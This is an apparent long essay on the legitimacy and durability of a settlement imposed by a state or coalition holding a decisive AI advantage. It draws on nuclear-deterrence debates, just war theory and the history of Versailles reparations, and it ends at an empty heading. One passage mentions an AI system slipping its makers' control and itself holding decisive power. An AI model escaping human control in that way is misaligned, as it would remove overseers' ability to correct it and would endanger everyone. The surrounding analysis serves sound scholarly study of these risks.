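# What a legitimate settlement could look like after one actor gains a decisive AI advantage

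## The question, its terms and the kinds of evidence

Some researchers think that whoever first builds artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people could become powerful enough to overrule every other government. Suppose a coalition of states has pooled its AI work, and its engineers report that their systems could disarm every rival military, probably without killing anyone, and that no rival could prevent this or do the same in return. The coalition's leaders must then choose whether to disarm their rivals, keep the ability in reserve and leave everyone else living at their discretion, hand the systems to some wider body, or publish them for anyone to use. Whatever they do, one party will have chosen the political arrangement under which the rest of the world lives. The question is which arrangements it could justify to the rest of the world, and which would last.

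The case adapts a scenario from *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable people at most mental work; superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. A project that builds AGI has to decide whose instructions the system follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows (an "intelligence explosion"), the board will control a system that no outside power can match. The board could use it to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, or block other projects by sabotage or persuasion. It might also give power back, but only if it chose to. Forethought calls all this speculative, though plausible if progress is fast enough.

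### Decisive advantage and who might hold one

A *decisive advantage* is a lead in AI-derived power large enough for its holder to get its way against all others and keep doing so. The *winner* is whoever holds it, whether or not there was a fight. Most authors use the term "decisive strategic advantage", but they disagree about how much it requires. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, require that the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers by every kind of power and sustain that position indefinitely. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, requires only that a state can knock out all other nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Only Patell and Guest's definition guarantees the winner time to govern, because a state could meet Pimpale's one year and fail it the next if it held back and its rivals rebuilt their forces.

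Forethought considers a private company the least likely holder of a decisive AI advantage, because its government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does and can seize it. A single state has no government above it, though other states might threaten war, or withhold parts that chipmakers need, until it shares its models. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be even harder to restrain. Within any of these, the advantage may really belong to a handful of people. For example, a chief executive whose AI systems obey him personally could outwit his board or ignore it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add the AI itself as a possible holder, if its makers lose control of it. In that case there would be no human winner to make a settlement, so the question would not apply.

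### Whether a decisive advantage is possible

Nuclear retaliation is the main obstacle. A state with a secure second-strike capability can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy some of the attacker's cities, so an attacker has to find and destroy nearly every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at about the same moment. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, argues that even superintelligent AI would probably not manage this. The operation has thousands of uncertain steps and can't be rehearsed, so nobody could reliably estimate its chance of success. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has only a 37% chance of destroying them all, if the chances are independent.

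Fearon thinks that even perfect missile defence would not make an attacker safe, since a threatened state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities or hide them on the seabed. His usual example is North Korea, which no great power can safely invade even though it has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two specialists in technology and national security, argued similarly in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a strike that misses one submarine has failed. But they allow that a state's deterrent can be vulnerable for a time. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well for parts of the Cold War, and Lalwani accepts that very fast AI progress could change their assessment.

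Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the fullest case on the other side, which rests on cost. Missile defence is uneconomic if an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million. But if AI did the leader's design, engineering and paperwork, the leader's interceptors might cost $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. It would then be worth building tens of thousands of interceptors, along with radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines. Pimpale thinks costs could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s.

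Pimpale's own figures support a smaller cost reduction. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration are the parts most open to automation, and everything else makes up 31% to 51% of spending. Removing research and administration entirely would therefore cut costs by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, manufacturing costs would also have to fall steeply. He expects that they would, because tests and engineering account for more of the price of many components than materials do, but this is the weakest step in the argument. The strike he describes would also kill people, tens of thousands by his estimate, unlike the bloodless disarmament in the opening case.

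Much of the disagreement is about time. Fearon's defender responds to each new threat with decoys, better-hidden weapons or new means of delivery, all of which take years. Shipbuilders began the first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). In a scenario from a paper published by OpenAI, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned boats was first deployed, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that boat's service. But the attacker also has to build things. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production processes and an army that has learned to use it. Robots cannot yet do much of the physical work. They have a success rate of 12% on real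 household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

So a winner would need a lasting lead, and present leads are short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The gap between developers can be smaller. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones.

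In some areas the gap is larger than these averages. British and American government testers found the Chinese model Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a leader that stopped releasing its best systems would cut off most of that supply. Chip production also constrains China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's even if the company smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the advanced memory AI chips use.

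A lead of a few months also matters more when technology advances faster. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think it likely that a century's worth of technological progress will happen in a decade if nobody agrees to slow AI down. At that rate, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace. Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

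Estimates of the chance that a country alone in having superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage differ widely. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts it at more than 50%, while a reader who had looked into the same question replied with less than 10%. Neither gives a calculation, so the estimates mostly show how much informed people disagree. The sceptics' best argument is nuclear deterrence, but deterrence protects only the nine states with nuclear weapons and any allies they would risk a nuclear war for. A winner that had to leave those countries alone could still dictate terms to a large part of the world, which would raise nearly all the same questions about a settlement.

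### What a settlement arranges, and what would make it legitimate

A *settlement* is the arrangement of political power, compensation and institutions that follows a war or a decisive shift in power. Power covers who commands, who can veto, and who keeps which territory and weapons. For the coalition, the first question of power is who has authority over the AI systems. Compensation covers who receives transfers and why. *Reparations* go to people who were wronged, while aid is given because recipients need it or because the giver considers it prudent. Institutions are the courts, assemblies and inspectors that apply the terms, and the procedure for changing those terms. The three depend on each other. For example, even a large yearly payment is closer to a gift than to a right if the winner can cancel it at will.

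A settlement is *legitimate* if it has a justified moral claim to people's acceptance. People can be wrong about whether it does. Whether they actually accept the settlement is a separate question, which a survey can measure. A settlement is *durable* if it lasts without renewed fighting or overthrow, which force alone can sometimes achieve.

Philosophers have proposed several tests of legitimacy. Under a consent test, an arrangement binds only those who freely agreed to it. A procedural test requires that everyone affected had a proper say in making the arrangement, whatever they think of the result. Under a rights test, a power is legitimate so long as it protects each person's life and liberty. Under a results test, rulers earn their authority by leaving people better off than they would otherwise be. An accountability test requires that people living under a power can question and remove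 those who hold it. A coalition that disarmed its rivals overnight would fail the consent and procedural tests, but it might go on to protect rights and govern well. The accountability test would be harder to pass, because nobody could remove the coalition against its will unless it first limited its own power.

The order that followed Reconstruction in the American South was durable and unjust. In 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to uphold the last Republican state governments there, and white Democrats took control of the region. Over the following decades Southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and segregation laws, backed by considerable violence, to shut Black citizens out of public life. Most white Americans, North and South, accepted this. The Civil War did not resume, and the order stood until the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965. It failed Black Southerners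 on every test above. They had never accepted it, but for nearly ninety years they lacked the means to overturn it.

### How this case differs from the end of a war

Most evidence about settlements comes from the ends of wars, and the coalition may not have fought one. A war usually leaves both sides knowing who lost, but an AI advantage is harder to observe. As Delaney points out, satellites can show roughly how large a rival's data centres are, but not what algorithms run inside them. The coalition's rivals may therefore not believe its engineers, and may refuse terms that a beaten army would accept. Much depends on how the winner acts, since a disarming strike of the kind Pimpale describes would start a war.

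There may also be no aggressor. *Jus post bellum*, the part of just war theory about what winners and losers may do and owe after a war, gives great weight to who was in the wrong. A country that merely fell seven months behind in AI has wronged nobody, so the winner has no grounds to punish it or demand reparations. If anyone owes compensation, it may well be the winner, for risking other people's lives while gaining its lead.

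Victors in past wars usually still needed something from the losers, such as trade, labour or help against the next enemy. A winner with an automated economy and army would not. Patell and Guest argue that this could make promises less reliable. States keep their word partly because they will deal with one another again, and partly because breaking it loses them money or reputation. Those losses may look trivial beside the gains from total dominance, and leaders who mean well today may change their minds once dominance comes within reach. This is a severe form of the *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side knows the other will later be able to gain by breaking it.

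Change would also come faster than treaty-makers are used to, so terms that looked fair at signing could become absurd within a few years. Forethought gives the example of votes in proportion to population. Once a country can create digital citizens, or raise children by machine, that rule gives more power to whichever member increases its population fastest.

Enforcement might also never lapse. Occupying armies go home, voters tire of paying for them, and dictators die, but AI systems that police a settlement could keep operating indefinitely. The result could be *lock-in*, in which nobody can change an arrangement even if people come to reject it. The winner could then keep its terms in force with very little effort, whether they were good or bad, which is a reason to worry more about legitimacy than negotiators of peace treaties have had to. Patell and Guest also raise the opposite possibility,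 that rivals may expect to catch up, in which case a promise of restraint has to hold only until they do.

All this affects how useful each kind of evidence is. Just war theory offers reasons for thinking that a victor has certain obligations, but they need reworking where nobody did wrong. The histories of Versailles and of Western Europe after 1945 let us examine causes closely, but only in very few cases. Statistical studies cover many more wars and can identify the terms that tend to accompany lasting peace, but negotiators choose terms to suit the conflict, so it is hard to tell whether the terms caused the peace. Experiments and surveys measure acceptance but cannot establish legitimacy. Formal models can identify the promises that a stronger party would have an interest in keeping, but their assumptions may not hold. The proposals written for AI, some of which amount to a world government,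 do address the coalition's situation, but nobody has tried them.

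## What just war theory permits and requires of a victor

Just war theory is the tradition of moral argument about when states may go to war and how they may fight. Its least developed part is jus post bellum, or justice after war. In *The ethics of war*, Frowe (2021) identifies its three concerns: restraining victors, helping with reconstruction and making peace last. Brian Orend complained in *Justice after War* (2002) that governments have signed treaties about starting and fighting wars, but never one about ending them. What a victor may do therefore depends largely on moral argument, and most of that argument starts from the premise that the loser committed a wrong.

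### From Augustine to Rawls

Augustine wrote in the early fifth century that people wage war to obtain peace. Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian of the sixteenth century, and Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist of the seventeenth, treated war as a crude substitute for a lawsuit. A state could fight to right a wrong if no court could do so. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel added a limit in 1758. *The responsibilities of victory* (Bellamy, 2008) quotes him as saying that a ruler with good cause may fight until he has obtained justice and made himself safe. If he demands more, he may give the other side a just cause of its own.

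In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant rejected the comparison between a victor and a court. He argued that only a superior can punish and that independent states have no superior, so a victor dictates terms by force, not as a judge of the loser's guilt. He concluded that the victor has no right to charge the loser for the cost of the war, and that the defeated people must keep their civil freedom and must not be made a colony.

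Most current work starts from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer argued that even an enemy nation keeps its right to exist and, except in extreme cases, to choose its own government. He thought victors could take over and rebuild a state only in the case of Nazi Germany, and even there he wanted the loss of independence to be temporary. John Rawls agreed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that occupiers should leave once peace is secure. In his view, they may restrict the defeated country's foreign policy for a time but must let it have a decent government of its own. He did not say how long the restrictions could last or who has to help set up the new government.

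### Orend's principles

In a 2000 book, Orend turned these scattered remarks into five principles. A victor should stop fighting once the war's aims are largely met, take no revenge, work with a legitimate local authority, avoid collective punishment and keep the terms proportionate. *Justice after War* developed these principles further, and Orend's later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven.

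| Principle | What the victor must or may do | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality and publicity | Offer measured terms and announce them openly | Revenge, secret terms and, in general, insisting on unconditional surrender |
| Rights vindication | Secure the rights whose violation justified the war, such as life, liberty, territory and sovereignty | A settlement that leaves those rights unprotected |
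| Discrimination | Distinguish between leaders, soldiers and civilians | Sweeping economic sanctions as a punishment |
| Punishment of leaders | Put the leaders of a blatant aggressor on trial in fair, public, international courts | Impunity for those leaders, or penalties out of proportion to the wrong |
| Punishment of soldiers | Investigate war crimes by soldiers on all sides | Trying only the losers |
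| Compensation | Claim money from the aggressor, within limits | In general, a poll tax on civilians; taking so much that the loser cannot rebuild |
| Rehabilitation | Reform the aggressor's institutions, for example by disarming it or retraining its police and judges | Changes out of proportion to how bad the regime was |

Orend allows a victor to replace a regime only if the war was just and properly fought and the old regime was illegitimate. The occupiers must also respect human rights throughout and aim for a government that is "minimally just", which is well short of ideal. They have succeeded once local people run a stable government of that kind by themselves. Orend thinks this probably takes eight to twelve years.

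Orend also says that if a victor breaks the rules, the parties should at least negotiate again or go to binding arbitration, and that a very serious breach may give the wronged side a just cause to resume the war. That threat may restrain an ordinary victor a little, but not one with a decisive advantage, because the wronged side would lose again. Such a victor would keep to Orend's principles only if it wanted to, or if it had given somebody else the means to enforce them.

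### The presumption against remaking a country

Rehabilitation is the most disputed principle on the list. Gary Bass, in *Jus Post Bellum* (2004), starts from the presumption that victors have no right to reconstruct a defeated country. Like Walzer, he thinks a political community gets its rights from the consent of its citizens, and losing a war doesn't cancel that consent. He compares the defeated country to a prisoner of war. The enemy may kill or capture a soldier during the fighting, but once the war is over, the soldier is just a citizen of another state, and his captors have to send him home.

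One of Bass's three grounds for restraint is that victors have no right to reshape a country for their own benefit, since this would turn even a just war into a war of conquest. Bass thinks George W. Bush made this mistake in 2003, when he defended denying Iraqi reconstruction contracts to countries that hadn't fought in the war. A better example is the French-led expedition to Ottoman Syria in 1860, after massacres of Christians. Other powers suspected French motives, so Napoleon III had to declare that his force would seek no territory, exclusive influence or trading privileges. When the French wanted to stay beyond their deadline of February 1861, they had to call an international conference to get three more months, after which they left.

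Proportionality is another reason against remaking a defeated enemy's political system. An army can't remake a country without first taking it over, so a government that sets out to transform its enemy is probably committing itself to total war. Transformation is also usually unnecessary, because defeat has already weakened the enemy's ability to attack. Disarmament or a change of border may be justified, but a new political system usually isn't. A coalition that could disarm its rivals without bloodshed would mostly avoid the risk of total war. But it would have even less need to transform them, since a rival that cannot resist is not much of a threat, whoever governs it.

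The last ground is cultural. Winning a war proves military strength but is little evidence that the victor's politics or values are better. After Napoleon's defeat, the victorious monarchies could stop France from attacking its neighbours, but Bass thinks they had no right to choose its government.

Bass's main exception is genocidal regimes. A government that tries to exterminate its own citizens has no claim to represent them, so there is no legitimate authority for the victor to respect. Bass thinks the victor then has a duty to build a new government, because stopping a genocide but leaving the killers in office would leave the job unfinished. He wants many other governments to take part so that the rebuilding doesn't become a conquest, and he thinks the aim should be a society without genocide, however imperfect. He would let almost anyone stop a genocide, but would rather not have an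 illiberal state design the political order that follows. He defends Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, which ended the Khmer Rouge's killings, and its installation of a new government, but he condemns the arbitrary arrests and torture that followed.

Bass leaves unresolved whether victors may remake aggressive dictatorships. Walzer thought the Allies were entitled to reconstruct Germany but not Japan, even though Japan's aggression also seemed to have deep roots in its political system. He distinguished the two because Nazism deliberately attacked the shared values that make restraint between states possible, by setting out to exterminate, exile and break up whole peoples. Bass finds this test hard to apply because it depends more on a regime's aims than on its actions. It would count against a militant leader with global ambitions who has killed relatively few people, and might spare a far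 bloodier one with local ambitions. But if aggression alone were enough, victors could remake nearly every country they had justly fought, and little would remain of the presumption against doing so. Bass settles for allowing victors to make the changes needed to prevent another war and placing the burden of proof on anyone who wants more. That doesn't help much when the nature of the regime is the most likely cause of the next war.

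### Leaving early or staying to rebuild

Bellamy, a scholar of international relations, divides writers on the subject into minimalists and maximalists, though he admits most move between the two. Minimalists think a victor may secure the rights it fought for and must then leave. Maximalists think victory brings extra duties, such as trying war criminals, governing where the old government has collapsed and helping to rebuild the economy.

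The best argument for minimalism is the record of victors, who have often sacked cities, annexed land and installed friendly rulers. If a victor's rights depend on its original cause for fighting, the loser and everyone else can check whether it has gone too far. A state that fought to recover a province, for example, has no further claim once the province is secure. A mandate to build a good society has no such limit, and people disagree about what a good society is. Bellamy warns that powerful states may pass off their own interests as a universal consensus. The older law of occupation also supports minimalism. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require an occupier to respect the laws already in force unless absolutely prevented from doing so.

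Maximalists argue that a victor has duties to the people of the defeated country. Many of them never supported the war, and a victor that destroyed their government and then left could expose them to hunger and armed gangs. Someone has to keep the hospitals open, and the victor's troops are already there. The 1949 Geneva Convention on the protection of civilians gives occupiers duties of this kind, such as ensuring supplies of food and medicine. The argument is most convincing when a state chose the war in order to change a regime, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003, because a government that justifies a war by the better state it will create can hardly refuse to help build that state.

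The same duty would be unfair to a country that was invaded and barely managed to drive the invader out. It could also discourage rescuers. Bellamy's example is Rwanda in 1994, where it would have been better for a neighbouring state to stop the genocide even if it couldn't afford years of rebuilding afterwards. In such cases he would give the duty to international institutions. He mainly objects that minimalism offers almost no guidance on a victor whose war was unjust, because it derives the victor's permissions from the justice of the war. He concludes that we should judge a peace separately from the war that produced it.

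Mark Evans points out a conflict within maximalism in *Moral Responsibilities and the Conflicting Demands of Jus Post Bellum* (2009). A just occupier must help with reconstruction, but it must also restore the country's self-government as soon as it reasonably can. The more ambitious the reconstruction, the longer people live under foreign rule. Ordinary occupiers have an incentive to finish because staying longer means spending more money and losing more soldiers. A winner whose machines did the work cheaply would have less incentive to leave, and could always find another institution to improve. A fixed date for leaving would therefore be very useful in that case, even if maximalists are right about how much help people need.

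### Whether a victor can judge its own cause

Both camps usually let the victor decide who was in the wrong. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Scepticism about Jus Post Bellum* (2012), thinks this invites serious injustice. A fair judge has nothing to gain from the verdict and no prejudice against the accused, but a victor often stands to receive the compensation it awards and has just fought the people it is judging. If just victors may punish, unjust ones will too, since they also believe they were right. Even when a victor judges fairly, the losers will probably see its verdict as revenge, which makes a lasting peace harder to build.

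Grotius's reply to this is that nobody else can judge. He compared sovereigns to people on the high seas, beyond the reach of any court, who keep their natural liberty to punish wrongdoers. Lazar answers that if no impartial court exists, we have a duty to set one up, because we know how badly people judge their own disputes. Cécile Fabre (2014), in *War's Aftermath and the Ethics of War*, thinks Lazar is attacking a view that few people defend. Most writers on the subject already worry about victor's justice, and many support international tribunals for reasons that Lazar would accept.

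Others would have a wider community do the judging. Tragbar (2025) finds this idea in Vitoria, who wrote of a community of all peoples. On her reading, that community's judicial system handles breaches of international law and tries to bring the wrongdoers back into the community. Bellamy's modern version relies on the UN Security Council. He admits the Council is neither perfect nor representative, but thinks its oversight would make abuse less likely.

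A winner with a decisive advantage could ignore the Security Council, or veto its decisions if it were a permanent member. Outside judgment would therefore work only if the winner agreed to it and couldn't easily back out later. Others could still learn something from whether it agreed. Alberico Gentili, a sixteenth-century Italian jurist, argued that a ruler who refuses impartial arbitration reveals doubts about his own case. An ordinary state might refuse because a bad ruling could leave it defenceless, but a winner could less plausibly give that reason.

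### Peace before the settling of scores

Lazar argues more generally that theories of justice after war look backwards too much. He separates the grounds of a duty (why someone has it) from its content (what it requires). He accepts that a war can create special duties between former enemies, but those duties need not consist of correcting each wrong done in the war. Both sides in a large war do so much wrong that sorting it all out could take generations, and meanwhile the survivors may be homeless or hungry. The first aim should be a lasting peace, which means relieving suffering and keeping resentment down. Punishment and compensation come second, and should wait or be dropped if they get in the way. Outsiders share these duties, since suffering and instability concern everyone. Kirkpatrick, in *After the Fire the Embers Still Burn*, defends a similar view built around stabilisation, aid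 and development.

Lazar tests this on amnesties. Suppose an enemy leader will surrender only if the victor promises not to put him on trial. Lazar asks how many innocent people the victor may let die in order to punish that leader, and suspects that punishment may not be worth even one innocent life. Bass agrees that peace must come before justice, but adds that justice can sometimes come later. It may have made sense to leave Slobodan Milosevic alone while he seemed to be the only Serb leader who could end the war in Bosnia. After Serbs overthrew him in 2000, the new government could send him to The Hague with little public protest. In *Beyond Just and Unjust Peace*, Ferraro and Freller similarly think that an armistice in Ukraine with concessions on both sides could be morally justifiable, though imperfect.

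Fabre thinks Lazar overstates his case. Countries that have just been at war differ from countries that have long been at peace, and what each did still affects what it may demand. Suppose one country invades another without a just cause and then asks for peace while its troops are still there. The defender may insist that they leave. If the invader had won, it could not rightfully insist on keeping the territory, however stable the resulting border. This seems right, and it limits how far a settlement can set aside past wrongs for the sake of future peace. Otherwise, an aggressor strong enough to guarantee peace could rightfully keep whatever it had taken.

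### When there was no aggressor

Leveringhaus and Khvostova point out that most of these arguments take self-defence against an aggressor as the standard case. Orend calls the parties "Aggressor", "Victim" and "Vindicator", terms that appear in the study questions for Oxford University Press' *War, Peacekeeping, and Transitional Justice*, a book chapter that covers his article. A coalition that simply built better AI than anyone else is none of these. If the right to impose terms comes from an aggressor's wrong, the coalition has no such right, however easily it could impose them. Whatever authority it does have depends on how it gained its lead.

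Suppose first that a rival fires missiles at the coalition's data centres, and the coalition uses its AI to disable the missiles and then the rival's armed forces. The coalition now has the rights of an ordinary just victor. It may keep the attacker disarmed, insist on inspections, call for an international trial of the leaders and claim some compensation. But it has these rights only against the attacker. Although its power extends over every state, the attack gives it no authority over those that took no part. Even its case for changing the attacker's government is weak, because on Bass's view it may change only what it must to prevent another war, and a country that can't mount a successful attack needs little changing.

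If the coalition merely reached a decisive AI advantage first, nobody has wronged it, so it may not punish other countries, demand reparations, rewrite constitutions, or disarm states that are leaving others alone. It still has the right to defend itself and others, and on Bass's view it may stop a genocide. It also shares the general duty to relieve suffering, and its wealth would probably make its share a large one. None of this gives it a right to rule. Kant thought that a menacing growth in one state's power wrongs its weaker neighbours even before the stronger state has done anything. If he was right, the coalition owes other countries some protection against itself.

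The hardest question for this coalition is what to do about a rival project that is dangerous without being aggressive. For example, a foreign company that means no harm might be about to run an AI system that its own engineers doubt they can control, and millions of people who had no say in the decision could die. The right to prevent this comes from the people at risk, whether or not anyone is an aggressor, and any state able to help could act on it. Grotius's limits on self-defence are a sensible guide to when a state may do so. The threat must be clear, specific and imminent, and there must be no other way to escape it. A general fear of future harm is not enough, so neither a rival that is merely catching up nor a nuclear arsenal that its owner has kept for decades without using would meet this test.

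Grotius's test may come too late for AI, because the last chance to stop a project may pass months before anyone can prove that it is dangerous. That is a good reason to relax the requirement of imminence when the harm would be irreversible. But the winner would benefit from declaring its rivals' projects dangerous, since stopping them would protect its lead, so a looser test makes it more important that somebody else applies it. A winner also has options that a weak state lacks. It might be able to monitor the project, share its own safety methods or build defences, and if any of these would work, it has no need to use force. If none would, it may stop the dangerous work, but it should publish its evidence, submit the decision to outside review and hold its own systems to the same standard. Stopping the work gives it no authority over the country where the project was.

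The coalition might reply that it should govern because it would govern well. Fabre's account of political authority gives this some support. She thinks officials have the power to govern if their directives help people enjoy their rights and fulfil their duties better than they could without a state or under any other feasible one. A coalition with superintelligent advisers might claim to meet that condition. But one feasible alternative is for the coalition to hand its systems to an institution in which other countries have a vote. It would therefore have to show that people's rights would be safer under its sole control, which it has an obvious interest in believing.

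Now suppose the coalition won by sabotage, say by corrupting its rivals' training runs and wrecking their chip factories. If it did this to stop a project that met the test above, its action may have been justified. Otherwise the coalition is the wrongdoer, and like Fabre's invader it cannot rightfully insist on keeping what it gained. Walzer's view of unjust wars suggests that the settlement could still be good but would not excuse the sabotage. The coalition would owe its rivals repairs, and perhaps much more. Lazar argues that an unjust aggressor should perhaps pay for reconstruction but must not control it, because people have no reason to trust the institutions it sets up. The coalition would still have to treat people in its power decently. It could also act against an imminent catastrophe, as anyone could, but others would have good reason to doubt its account of the danger. How much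 authority it loses would depend on what it did, since disabling a few servers is a much smaller wrong than killing people.

A coalition that gained a decisive AI advantage first, without wronging anyone, would still become an aggressor if it then disarmed peaceful rivals, even if nobody died.

The rivals in an AI race may well have sabotaged one another, each claiming self-defence. Vattel held that a state whose cause is doubtful may fight only for a fair compromise and must stop as soon as its enemy offers or accepts one. Bellamy calls this a "reasonable fiction", because modern states hardly ever admit that their cause is doubtful. Rivals would find it easier to agree on terms before anyone had won, while each could still imagine losing.

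## The case of Versailles, 1919 to 1932

The Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War between Germany and the Allies, is a well-known example of victors judging their own case. Germany had asked for an armistice in 1918 on the understanding that the peace would follow the Fourteen Points, President Woodrow Wilson's programme for a moderate settlement. The Allies then bargained with one another in Paris for months. They handed the Germans a finished draft on 7 May 1919 and accepted objections only in writing.

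According to the notes to the US State Department's *Section I.—General Provisions (Art. 231 to 244)*, the German delegation accepted that Germany owed compensation to the occupied parts of Belgium and France, because it had violated Belgian neutrality. The delegation disputed most of the other claims and wanted an impartial court to arbitrate them if the Allies insisted. On 22 June the National Assembly voted 237 to 138 to sign, but with a declaration that Germany did not accept blame for the war. The Allies refused any conditions. The next day the German government agreed to sign, "yielding to superior force", and added that it still considered the terms unjust.

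### What the treaty demanded

Germany lost about 13% of its territory and all its colonies, according to the University of Oregon's *The Burden of Reparations*. It had to cut its army to 100,000 men and its navy to 15,000, and give up tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied troops would occupy the Rhineland, on Germany's western border, for up to fifteen years. Germany also had to pay reparations. The treaty called for 20 billion gold marks (then about $5 billion) by May 1921 and left an Allied Reparation Commission to set the total.

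Article 231 became the treaty's most hated clause. In it, Germany accepted responsibility for the damage that it and its allies had caused in a war imposed by their aggression. The drafters wanted a legal basis for reparations, and in Article 232 they limited the debt to damage suffered by civilians. John Maynard Keynes, a British Treasury economist who soon became the treaty's most famous critic, was one of the three men who revised the wording. The clause does not contain the word "guilt", but the German delegation's translation made Germany the "author" of the damage, and Germans came to call the clause the guilt article. The Allies had not meant it to assign guilt, but they did think Germany was guilty, and they never corrected the German reading. Austria and Hungary signed the same clause, and neither made an issue of it.

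### What 132 billion marks meant

In 1921 the Reparation Commission set Germany's total reparations at 132 billion gold marks. Its *Schedule of payments, May 5, 1921* (1921), usually called the London Schedule, required Germany to hand over bonds for this sum in three series. Each year Germany would owe 6% of the face value of the bonds in issue, made up of 5% interest and 1% towards paying them off.

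| Series | Face value (billion gold marks) | When the Commission could issue the bonds | Yearly cost at 6% (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | From July 1921 | 0.7 |
| B | 38 | From November 1921 | 2.3 |
| C | 82 | Only once Germany's payments were large enough to cover them | 4.9 |

Germany's yearly payment was 2 billion marks plus 26% of the value of its exports. With exports then worth about 4 billion, it would pay about 3 billion a year, almost exactly the yearly cost of the A and B bonds. At that rate it would finish paying for them in about 37 years, with nothing left over for the C bonds. Exports would have had to rise nearly sixfold, to about 23 billion marks, to cover all three series. The Allies could therefore realistically expect only 50 billion of the 132 billion marks.

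*The Myths of Reparations* (Marks, 1978) argues that this was deliberate. Allied experts knew that Germany could not pay 132 billion, but voters in France, Belgium and Italy would not have tolerated a lower figure. The C bonds let their governments announce a huge sum without expecting to collect it. Germany had offered 50 billion on 24 April 1921, eleven days before the schedule. Marks's earlier article, *Reparations Reconsidered* (1969), called the schedule a "tremendous German victory".

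Thies (2024), in *Reparations, Hyperinflation, Unemployment and the Rise of Adolph Hitler*, objects that people act on what they may have to pay in future, not on what they turn out to have paid. A debt that grows with exports gives the debtor a reason not to recover. This probably mattered less for individual firms, because the German government had to reimburse exporters in German currency for the levy on their sales. But the government itself had little reason to hurry the recovery. Marks is probably right about what the experts expected, but the fiction did harm, because the politicians who deceived French voters about the C bonds also told German voters that they owed 132 billion gold marks.

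### The payments

Germany paid the first billion in full in the summer of 1921, while Allied troops held Düsseldorf and the customs posts of western Germany. The Allies then gave back the customs posts, and Germany paid little more in cash until late 1924. It kept delivering coal and timber, but rarely as much as it owed. By January 1923 it had missed its coal quota in 34 of the previous 36 months.

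Britain wanted German trade to recover and proposed four years without payments. France had devastated provinces to rebuild and would agree to a pause only if it could hold mines, forests or customs posts as security. The Commission voted three to one, with Britain against, to declare Germany in default. On 11 January 1923 French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region. The German government called on workers there to strike and printed money to support them. The mark, which had been falling for years, became worthless.

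Germany gave up its resistance that September. By Marks's figures, the occupation brought in nearly 900 million gold marks after expenses. But France could not exploit its success, because the franc was falling and France needed American loans that required the approval of the bank J. P. Morgan. The bank was also arranging a loan to Germany, and it insisted on terms that made it almost impossible to punish Germany for a future default.

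The Dawes Plan of 1924 lowered Germany's yearly payment to 1 billion marks, with an increase to 2.5 billion after five years. Germany paid into an account at its own central bank, and an Allied committee decided when it was safe to convert the money into foreign currency. Germany met these terms almost in full, helped by foreign loans at least as large as the payments. The Young Plan of 1929 reduced the payments again and spread them over 59 years, to 1988. In return for Germany's acceptance, the Allies withdrew their troops from the Rhineland in 1930, five years early.

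Then the Depression reached Germany. In 1931 President Herbert Hoover proposed a one-year pause on all debts between governments. At Lausanne in 1932 the creditors agreed to settle for a final payment of 3 billion marks, but they would not ratify the deal unless the United States forgave their own war debts. The United States refused. Germany never made the payment, and its creditors did not settle what remained of its interwar debts until 1953.

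Germany had paid about 20.6 billion gold marks in all. In the early years it handed over its own coal, timber and state property, so Thies goes too far when he thinks one could say it paid nothing. But he is largely right that in the later years it borrowed the money abroad, then defaulted on the loans. Marks cites a 1931 estimate that between 1924 and 1930 Germany's foreign debts grew by 18.2 billion marks more than its foreign assets, while it paid 10.3 billion in reparations. Foreign investors, many of them American, therefore bore much of the cost.

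### Whether Germany could have paid

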